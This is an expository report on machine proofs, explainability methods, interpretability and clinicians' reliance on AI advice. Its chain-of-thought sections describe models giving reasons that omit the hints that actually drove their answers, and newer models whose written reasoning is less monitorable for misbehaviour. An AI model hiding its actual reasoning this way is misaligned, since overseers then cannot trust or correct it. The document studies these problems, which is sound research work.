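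Alpöge first said that an ordinary paper would have taken more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this was a joke, that the true figure was about 60,000, and that most of the material was probably unnecessary. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, with a more readable edition of about 300,000. The original's 17 million lines were more than 200 times the length of the compact edition, so they were a poor measure of how complicated a proof had to be.

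People have understood parts of the proof. Rubinstein, with the help of three AI systems, wrote a 265-page draft guide in the style of ordinary number theory. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from a central inequality about sums over powers of primes, but does not prove that inequality. The guide reduces the inequality to 13 further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and relies on the Lean version for some of what it needs. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a shorter derivation but also leaves a necessary arithmetic bound unproved. A reader of either account can see why the Riemann hypothesis would be true if certain estimates hold, but has to turn to the machine's proof for the estimates.

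That is considerable progress for less than two weeks, and many mathematicians are trying to go further. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of them filled a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear a talk about the proof. It is too early to say that people cannot understand the argument, but they do not yet understand all of it, and the software confirmed it long before they could.

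Machine reasoning may be hard to follow more because there is so much of it than because it is strange. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, and compares its approach to the brute-force search that Deep Blue used to win at chess. This is weak evidence, because Zador is not a mathematician and based an accompanying map of the proof on automated analysis. But if Zador is right, the most celebrated machine proof so far does not rely on concepts that people lack.

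### What mathematicians want from a proof

Within a week of the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter warning against treating success at solving problems as an end in itself. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal, "conceptual understanding and insight".

Until recently, a mathematician who proved a difficult theorem had almost always understood something new, so prizes and jobs for proofs also rewarded understanding. AI systems can now supply the proof without the understanding. Tao (2026) warned of this in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a few weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Tao describes five stages through which a result becomes part of mathematics. Someone has to find a proof, verify it and explain it clearly, and then other mathematicians have to absorb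 it and build it into the standard theory of the field. AI speeds up the first two stages far more than the last two, so Tao expects a growing backlog of correct proofs that nobody has absorbed.

Tao also thinks that current AI systems explain proofs badly because, although their grammar is almost perfect, they often dwell on trivial points and rush through, or even obscure, the most original parts. A human author who found a step difficult usually leaves signs of it, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers know where to slow down. A polished machine text can make every step look equally easy. The same could presumably happen when a model explains a diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know which step was doubtful.

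Some of these problems come from what developers reward. Gamburd points out that a proof checker gives the same result for a clear proof and an unreadable one, so training a system on that result doesn't favor the clear one. Developers can train models to write solutions that are easier to check. Mathematicians could also change their own incentives. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for a good "motivated explanation" of a result, comparable to the credit traditionally given for proving one.

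In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further, arguing that something counts as a proof only if people can share it, understand it and learn from it. By that definition, nobody has yet proved the Riemann hypothesis. This seems to be mostly a disagreement about the word "proof". The checks establish that the hypothesis is true, and a mathematician who needs it for another theorem can use it today. They are right that something valuable is missing, but they could say so without denying that the machine's argument is a proof.

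The medalists' complaint applies only partly outside mathematics. Understanding is the purpose of pure mathematics, so a correct result that teaches nobody anything is disappointing. A patient with appendicitis mainly wants the right diagnosis and would probably accept one that taught the surgeon nothing. The complaint applies more to courts, because litigants are usually entitled to reasons as well as a result.

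### How machine proofs of Euclid differ

Complaints that AI proofs are hard to follow mostly come from individual readers of individual proofs. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, looked for a measurable difference between AI and human proofs. They had language models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook that builds geometry and number theory from a few definitions and assumptions. The models completed five runs, three by Claude Opus 4.6 and one each by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. For each proposition, the model could cite only the starting definitions and assumptions and earlier propositions, and did not see the human proof.

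The researchers compared the Opus proofs with those in Thomas Heath's standard English translation. For each pair of proofs, they divided the number of results that both cited by the number that at least one cited. If one proof cites four results, another cites five, and they share three, the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. The average similarity between the Opus proofs and Heath's was about 0.37. Among the three Opus runs, it was about 0.68.

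The second figure compares a model with itself, and one model can be expected to make similar choices each time. The researchers report that the other two models' proofs were also generally closer to Opus's than to Heath's. But Heath was the only human author in the comparison. Two human geometers working separately might also agree only 37% of the time, in which case the models' low similarity to Heath would not be specific to AI.

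The models relied on foundations much more than Heath did. About 40% of the citations in the Opus proofs were to definitions, postulates and "common notions" (general assumptions such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other), compared with 13% in Heath's. In Book V, for example, Heath proves Proposition 18 by contradiction from three earlier theorems. The AI proof builds the argument directly from the definition of proportion, so the two proofs share no citations. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". People normally cite a useful theorem once they have proved it, to save effort, but the models often rebuilt part of the argument.

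Part of the gap probably arises because Heath often uses a definition without citing it, whereas the models were told to list everything they used. The researchers' classification of the proofs supports this explanation. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same path as Heath's at a different level of detail, 5% had identical citations, and 27% took a different route. The share that took a different route was 7% for Fable 5.1 and 35% for GPT-6 Astra. Citation habits do not explain the whole gap, however, because the models also tended to cite theorems from further back in the book.

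The way the researchers presented the earlier results might also have encouraged the models to start from foundations. In a further experiment, they gave GPT-6 Astra easier access to the theorems from earlier books, and its proofs became slightly more like Heath's. But foundations still made up 42% to 48% of its citations, and telling it to prefer established theorems had almost no effect. The tendency therefore seems fairly stable, at least for this model and this book.

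The Opus proofs averaged 568 words and Fable's 702, compared with 314 for Heath's. GPT-6 Astra's averaged only 375, even though they cited the most sources. Li and colleagues measured style and did not test readers, so their suggestion that readers have to work harder when a proof keeps returning to distant results is plausible but untested. Some students might prefer a proof from definitions, since they would not have to look up the theorems in between. To find out which is easier to understand, researchers would have to give people both versions and test what they had learned.

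### Checking without a proof checker

Mathematicians agreed long ago on what counts as a proof, and a small program can check any proof against that standard, so they can use a theorem they do not yet understand. The check works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and anyone can repeat it before relying on the result.

Biopsies and later outcomes give doctors only a partial substitute, and judges lack even that. Many medical conditions have no such test, or the result comes after treatment has to begin. When the decision is about treatment, nobody can observe how the patient would have fared with a different treatment.

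Lean could still check parts of a decision, such as whether a drug dose follows from a formula and the patient's recorded weight. It could not confirm that someone had weighed the patient correctly, or that the formula suits a patient with failing kidneys. *Automation Without Understanding* recommends that AI systems put the critical claims in consequential decisions into a form that software can check, but acknowledges that a valid proof can start from false premises. In medicine and law, most disputes are about the premises. If doctors and judges cannot follow a superhuman system's reasoning, what could check a diagnosis or a judgment the way a proof checker checks a theorem?

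## What explanations of an opaque system reveal and what they miss

Doctors and judges have no equivalent of a proof checker, so they often try to check a decision by asking for an explanation. When an AI system makes the decision, researchers can probe the system from outside, read the reasoning it writes, or examine the network itself. Each method can produce true statements about a decision without exposing a mistake in it.

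Suppose a hospital admits a patient from triage if

2 × lactate + heart rate/20 ≥ 10

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. One patient has a lactate of 2.0 and a heart rate of 130 beats per minute, but a nurse enters the heart rate as 100. The patient gets 4 points for lactate and 5 for heart rate, a score of 9, and the hospital refuses admission. The correct heart rate would have given 6.5 points and a score of 10.5, so the hospital should have admitted the patient. No real hospital would use such a crude rule, but it is simple enough that if an explanation fails to reveal the error, complexity cannot be the reason.

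### Probing from outside

Post-hoc methods treat the system as a sealed box. They vary the input, record what happens to the output, and summarise the pattern.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, approximates the system near one case with a simple weighted sum. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe the procedure. Software generates many slight variations of the case, records the system's output *f*(*x*) for each, and fits

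*g*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₚ*x*ₚ

LIME chooses the weights that minimize the average of (*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*))². A large positive weight means that raising that feature raises the output, at least near this case. The triage score is already a weighted sum, so LIME would recover its weights, 2 for lactate and 0.05 for heart rate. For a more complicated system, the weights are only an approximation, and they can change if LIME varies the case more widely.

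SHAP uses an idea from game theory to divide the output among the features. The contribution of feature *j* is

Φⱼ = Σ [|*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)!/*d*!] × [*v*(*J* and *j*) − *v*(*J*)]

Here *d* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *J* of features that leaves out *j*. The term *v*(*J*) is the average output when the features in *J* keep this patient's values and the others vary as they do across all patients. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *J* come before *j*. SHAP reveals the patient's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the expected output changes when the value of *j* is revealed.

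If the average patient has a lactate of 1.5 and a heart rate of 90, the average triage score is 7.5. Revealing this patient's lactate adds 1 point in either order, and revealing the recorded heart rate adds 0.5, which brings the score to 9. With the correct heart rate, SHAP would give heart rate 2 points, twice as much as lactate. The explanation describes the calculation accurately, but it makes heart rate, the patient's most alarming reading, look less important than lactate.

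A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision:

minimise ‖*v*‖, subject to decision(*x* + *v*) ≠ decision(*x*)

The list *v* contains the change to each feature, and ‖*v*‖ measures the overall size of those changes. For the triage patient, "lactate 0.5 higher would have meant admission" is true, because the score would have been 5 + 5 = 10. But this explanation hides the error, because it takes the recorded heart rate as given and directs attention to the lactate reading, which was correct.

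"A heart rate 20 beats higher would have meant admission" is also true, and would alert anyone who knew that the patient's heart rate was really 130. The statement the software produces depends on how it compares the two scales. If one unit of lactate counts the same as one beat per minute, the lactate change is far smaller. The heart rate change is smaller only if one unit of lactate counts as more than 40 beats per minute.

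### How much a local explanation can establish

People use the explanation of one decision to draw conclusions about others. For example, a doctor who learns that lactate counted heavily in one decision will expect the system to admit similar patients with a higher lactate. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove that common explanations often support no such conclusions.

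They start with every system that the user considers possible. Some of these would give this patient the output that the patient in fact received, and they call that set *F*(predict). A smaller set, *F*(explain), contains only those for which the same explanation would also be correct. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample *S* of other cases,

Pr(*F*(explain) allows fewer patterns of outputs on *S* than *F*(predict)) > 0

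In other words, the explanation has to rule out some way the system might have treated other people.

A user who already knows that the hospital's system adds up two weighted readings can work out the entire rule from LIME's weights and the patient's score. But if the user knows only that the output changes smoothly, the system could follow those weights in a tiny region around this patient and score patients outside it in almost any way.

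Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several methods. They treat LIME as a variant of the gradient, which is the slope of the output at the patient's exact values. In their results, a decision tree is a system that reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the system could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function | the slope is limited and cannot change abruptly |
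| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor (a simple rule that usually gives the same decision) | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a tree of any depth or any continuous function | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | none of these | the system is any of these |

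The result holds for SHAP, even though SHAP takes account of many patients, because it uses only the overall average and the outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the patient. If laboratories measured lactate finely enough, almost nobody else would have exactly the same value, so a deep enough tree could treat everyone else in any way. Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the proofs also cover any finite number of them.

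A counterfactual reveals more if it is known to be the closest, because the system would then have refused anyone who differed less from the patient than the counterfactual does. But software usually searches for a close counterfactual and cannot guarantee that it has found the closest.

These are worst-case results. The proofs rely on functions that can change abruptly between one patient and the next, and a trained system's output may change much more smoothly. Günther and colleagues also count only what a user can rule out with certainty, and leave open whether many explanations could make some systems very unlikely. The theorems cover only data in tables, such as loan applications and laboratory results, so they do not apply directly to language models.

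Institutions should therefore give information about the system as well as about the individual case. Suppose a counterfactual patient scores 10.4 and the hospital guarantees that the score never changes by more than 2 points per unit of lactate. The system would then also admit anyone with the same heart rate whose lactate is within 0.2 of the counterfactual patient's.

Even so, an informative explanation may not help the person who receives it much. The triage rule is very simple, and every explanation of it is informative, but none of them would reveal the nurse's typing error, because the error is not part of the rule.

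### Which errors an explanation can expose

A common argument for explanations is that people can check them against common sense. If LIME shows that asking for a larger loan raised an applicant's chances, the applicant can object that this makes no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the applicant's intuition is correct and LIME's approximation is close enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for some input close to the applicant's, though it may still be right for the applicant.

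Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. If two almost identical applicants should receive the same decision and only one is approved, at least one decision is wrong, but the mistake may be the approval. Most models make some errors, so a bank could accept the objection and still let the refusal stand.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would give the bank reason to reverse its decision. One is an incorrect input. In the triage example, the nurse could enter 130 instead of 100 and see the score rise to 10.5. The hospital could reject this evidence only by questioning the rule it uses for everyone.

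Another is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose 35 of 100 such models would admit a patient and 65 would not. Whichever decision the record warrants, at least 35 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about this patient. The patient can use this fact without understanding any of the models, although the hospital could answer that it had good reason to prefer the one it chose.

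The third is relevant evidence that the model never received. If a detection program flags a student's essay as cheating, for example, the student might show earlier drafts. Even if the program's result fits its inputs, the student may not have cheated.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a case much like the triage error. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show too high a ratio of debt to income. If the bank says that it would have approved a ratio below a certain level, and Aisha knows that hers is already lower, she can spot the mistake. But the bank may instead give her an equally true counterfactual that does not reveal it. Huang and Grote suggest that the bank show her its records and ask whether they are correct. This would also work at triage, where a nurse with the record and the patient could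 find the error in seconds without any explanation of the rule.

Counterfactuals are more useful for exposing discrimination. A rejected job applicant who learns that the system would have offered an interview to a white candidate with the same record has a strong complaint. However, the applicant has to receive that counterfactual, and an employer has no incentive to volunteer it. The number of counterfactuals to test also grows quickly with the number of characteristics. A system might treat applicants differently only if they are both white and male, so testing two characteristics takes three counterfactuals, one for each characteristic and one for both together. Testing ten yes-or-no characteristics takes 1,023.

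Huang and Grote also consider people who do not fit a generally accurate model. In their example, a model predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan, and vegan diets can lead to a shortage of iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern does not apply to him. But thalassaemia can also cause anaemia and fatigue, so the prediction might be right for a reason the model did not use. The counterfactual helps Yaojun question the model's reasoning, but he would need a doctor to tell him whether the prediction was wrong.

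Huang and Grote are somewhat more optimistic about counterfactuals than Freiesleben and colleagues, partly because they set a lower standard. They ask whether the information justifies reviewing a decision, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it justifies reversing one. Evidence of an error nearby could reasonably be enough for a person to look at the case again, provided they also look at the inputs.

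### The model's own account

Language models can explain their answers in words, and reasoning models such as o1 do so before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. A model generates each new word from the text so far, so the written steps can influence the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot. The chain may also restate the inputs. If a triage model wrote "heart rate 100, only slightly raised", a nurse who had just measured a different rate might notice the mistake.

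But a model may write steps that lead to its answer without having used them to reach it. Researchers test for this by asking a question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Suppose a model switches to the answer suggested by a hint on 80 of 200 questions, and its chain of thought mentions the hint in 20 of those 80. By this test, its reasoning is faithful 25% of the time. In the other 60 cases, it gives different reasons for an answer it probably took from the hint, though some switches may be chance, since models do not always give the same answer twice. When Anthropic ran tests of this kind in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about a quarter of the time.

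In a hospital, the hint might be the referring doctor's suspected diagnosis. If a model adopted that diagnosis but cited only the symptoms in its explanation, the doctor would appear to have an independent second opinion.

Hint tests cover only influences that researchers have thought of and planted. A chain of thought could mention the hint and misdescribe everything else. To measure faithfulness fully, researchers would have to compare the chain with the model's actual reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can yet read the model's internal computation well enough to do so.

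Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore measure two things that are easier to observe. Legibility is whether a person can follow the chain of thought, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning the person would need to reach the same answer. Each has a scale from 0 to 4. A chain in a language the user did not use scores 0 for legibility but can still score 4 for coverage if a translation would contain every step. A chain that is easy to read but leaves out several important steps might score 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage.

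Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, graded the chains. To test it, the researchers deliberately damaged good chains. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language lowered legibility to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Removing important steps lowered coverage, but the remaining text often still scored well for legibility.

They then graded five models on difficult questions, mostly in science and mathematics. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was both the grader and one of the models tested, had the highest coverage. Grading with a different Gemini model gave similar results, though a grader from another company would have been a better check.

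The impressive scores cover only questions that the models answered correctly. Emmons and colleagues excluded wrong answers to avoid confusing poor reasoning with hidden reasoning. But a hospital or court investigating a mistake needs to follow the reasoning behind a wrong answer, and the study did not test this. The researchers also graded the models' full internal reasoning chains, while users of a commercial product may see only a summary.

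A chain of reasoning with perfect scores can still be unfaithful, because it could give a complete argument for an answer the model reached another way. It would then be a good justification, like the notes that earned full marks in the Boston study, and still useful, because a doctor can check each step against the patient's record whether or not the model used it.

### Whether readable reasoning will last

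Emmons and colleagues used difficult questions because a model may be unable to answer them without writing out its steps. *The AI Black Box* (2025), an essay on medical AI, similarly contrasts a mysterious illness, which a model may have to work through in writing, with an obvious abnormality on an X-ray, which it may explain only because it was trained to. The model could stop explaining such X-rays without getting any worse at reading them, so perhaps nobody would notice.

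Whether a task requires written steps also depends on the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has also found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and so less useful for detecting misbehaviour. The high scores from 2025 may therefore be out of date. If the trend continues, the systems that most exceed human experts will also have the least need to write out their reasoning.

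Developers could also make reasoning less readable by building models that pass lists of numbers instead of words from one step to the next, or by rewarding short or reassuring chains of reasoning. *The AI Black Box* adds that emergency medicine might favour fast systems over ones that explain themselves, but it gives no data. None of this is inevitable, because developers can track legibility and coverage and refuse changes that reduce them, though this would sometimes mean giving up speed or accuracy.

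Some problems would remain even if every chain of reasoning stayed readable. *The AI Black Box* gives the example of a system that offers a clinically appropriate explanation for each patient, but whose recommendations vary with insurance status or postcode across the population. A hospital could discover this only by comparing many patients.

### Reading the network's internals

If a model can reason without writing out its steps, researchers have to look inside the network to see how it reasons. Much of a language model consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron produces a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by that activation, to the model's running calculation. Anyone who has the model can record all of these numbers, but finding out what they mean is difficult.

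Researchers long thought that individual neurons were a poor starting point for explaining a network, because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several concepts into each neuron. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts, but they were then studying an approximation that might differ from the model itself.

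In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mostly mistaken. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, and estimates that roughly 90% of cases in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

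Better tools and newer models account for part of the difference. Cammarata also thinks many apparently unrelated responses have a common history. One neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two separate functions. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one function and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it.

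*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tests whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. AI agents studied neurons in another Qwen model and wrote the descriptions. A second model then used them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, because even a vague description of a neuron that responds to Colorado is enough to tell a passage about Denver from random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that a replacement could have undone. They also found that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

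Anthropic's research supports the same general conclusion with a different method. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. One neuron fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it contributes the name "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

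Researchers can also look for concepts that a model is ready to express but has not written. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a technique for this, the Jacobian lens, and used it to find reasoning that did not appear in the model's output. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) had a version that found intermediate steps more reliably. Such a tool might one day show that a diagnostic model had considered a patient's insurance status without mentioning it. But it can find only concepts that the model could put into words, so it might miss the kind of alien concept that Pierucci and colleagues worry about.

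### From neurons to a whole judgement

An AI model's diagnosis involves far more neurons than anyone can consider together. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced small circuits through a language model and found that about 100 neurons controlled its choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" in a grammar test. Weighing a patient's symptoms against a medical history is a much more complex task.

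Tigges and colleagues switched off all but the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons they tested in each layer (7.8%), and the model's predictions became only slightly worse. In a model with 40 such layers, that would leave 12,800 active neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), or 12.8 million activations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Even if every neuron had an accurate label, nobody could read the list and see why the model had chosen one diagnosis over another.

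The number of neurons needed also seems to grow as models improve. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the smallest needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest needed only 21.5%. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about 20 times as many in total. The post's title overstates the disagreement, since individual neurons could be easy to understand even if a model uses many of them. Still, the growing total suggests that a superhuman model would be harder to follow as a whole.

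A list of active neurons also doesn't show how they combine. A model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might have active neurons for fever, low blood pressure and recent surgery. A doctor would expect all three and want to know whether the diagnosis depended on the surgery and why the model hadn't diagnosed a blood clot instead. To answer, researchers would have to trace how the neurons affected each other and switch some off to see what changed. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to alter many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although the neurons generally represented related concepts.

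Researchers can already answer narrower questions about a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to help an auditor discover behaviours that developers had deliberately trained into models. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who wants to know whether a hospital's model responds to a patient's race may therefore get a useful answer without understanding how the model makes its diagnoses.

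Some leading research teams have moved towards narrower questions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how their team at Google DeepMind shifted its focus from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific problems. Anthropic's team once aimed to understand networks fully, but Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on monitoring models and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. Full understanding may still be possible, and Cammarata is more hopeful about it than he used to be, but hospitals and courts should not expect a complete account of a model's decisions soon.

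Even a complete explanation of a decision would not justify it. In the triage example, it would show that the system had handled a heart rate of 100 exactly as its designers intended. In a negligence case, it might show which facts led a model to conclude that the defendant should have foreseen an injury. A judge would still have to decide whether those facts were true and whether they supported that conclusion under the law.

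## How people respond to decisions they cannot follow

A doctor who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning still has to decide whether to act on its advice. Because they cannot check the reasoning, some doctors reject good advice and others accept bad advice. But a doctor may be able to tell good advice from bad without understanding how the system produced it.

### When overriding a better system pays

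Suppose an AI system gives the right answer in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a doctor does so in 80, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 72 cases and both are wrong in 2. They disagree in the other 26, where the AI is right 18 times and the doctor 8 times. If the doctor catches a share *c* of the AI's 8 errors and wrongly overrides a share *w* of its 18 correct answers, then

correct decisions = 90 + 8*c* − 18*w*

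A doctor who always defers to the system gets 90 cases right. Overriding it improves on this only if, among the cases where the two disagree, the share of the system's errors that the doctor catches is more than 2.25 times the share of its correct answers that the doctor wrongly overrides. A doctor who catches half of these errors and wrongly overrides a tenth of the correct answers gets 92.2 cases right. One who catches half of the errors but wrongly overrides three tenths of the correct answers gets 88.6, which is worse than always deferring. Tossing a coin at every disagreement gives 85.

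Doctors have to be more selective about overriding an AI as it improves. If the AI were right in 98 cases, the share of its errors that a doctor caught would have to be more than 12.25 times the share of its correct answers that the doctor wrongly overrode. A doctor who wrongly overrode a tenth of the correct answers could not make up for it even by catching every error.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, which is often unrealistic. If the AI's errors were missed brain haemorrhages, and a wrong override only led to an unnecessary second scan, catching one error might be worth five wrong overrides. Overriding would then do more good than harm as long as *c* was more than 0.45 times *w*.

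An explanation can raise a doctor's accuracy by helping the doctor tell good advice from bad, or just by making the doctor follow the AI more often. Suppose that with explanations, a doctor catches 30% of the AI's errors instead of 50%, and wrongly overrides 10% of its correct answers instead of 30%. If the AI is right more than half the time, the doctor makes more correct decisions overall, even though more of the AI's errors get through. Researchers can detect this only if they report results separately for right and wrong advice.

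### Doctors who accept bad advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty AI system. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. About half of those who saw the AI's predictions also saw image-based explanations of them.

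Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they were given a standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the predictions came from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased, and explanations did not prevent the harm.

Experience only partly protects people against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced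 readers.

The researchers invented the product and chose its errors, so the experiment cannot show how often radiologists make mistakes with a real one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that readers in a more recent mammogram study also followed wrong AI recommendations. The study had only six readers, but they read 200 examinations without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heat maps of the regions that most influenced its answer. Doctors may also have a legal motive for going along with AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that those who disagree with it may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

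### Doctors who reject good advice

Other experiments suggest that doctors lose more by ignoring AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. The median scores were 76% and 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have it. The physicians who had the model did not use most of what it could have contributed, though it is unclear from the scores whether they rejected its advice or failed to ask for it.

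In a trial reported in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 participants to look for bleeding inside the skull in brain scans from 50 cases. Participants reviewed every case in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with the answer plus annotations on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the trial. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists, the rest were less experienced, and the AI's advice was right 80% of the time.

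Participants tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain, and they lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting incorrect advice. This difference may be partly because the AI was right in 40 cases and wrong in 10, which gave participants four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept incorrect advice. Someone who misjudged a fifth of each kind would reject eight correct recommendations and accept two incorrect ones. The result therefore does not show that doctors are more inclined to distrust AI than to trust it too much.

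The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice, especially in difficult cases with bleeding. When the annotated advice was correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI. Someone who was right 80% of the time unaided would then be right about 88% of the time. But these figures exclude cases where the AI was wrong, in which a persuasive annotation could do the most harm. Checking the annotations also took effort, and participants did not read the scans significantly faster.

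*Calibrating Reliance* reports similar results from more than 300 medical professionals in six kinds of diagnosis, including knee scans and heart tracings. They made their own decision first, then saw the AI's. The advice raised average accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and ignoring good advice was more common and more damaging than following bad advice.

Training may help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial of AI that makes suggestions while the doctor talks to the patient, cites recent work in which doctors seemed to benefit more from language models if they had been trained to use them.

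### Which explanations help doctors

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

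Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who had no AI. A plain diagnosis added 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses added 2.5, but both gains could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes, but their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model only partly support this.

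| Form of advice | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

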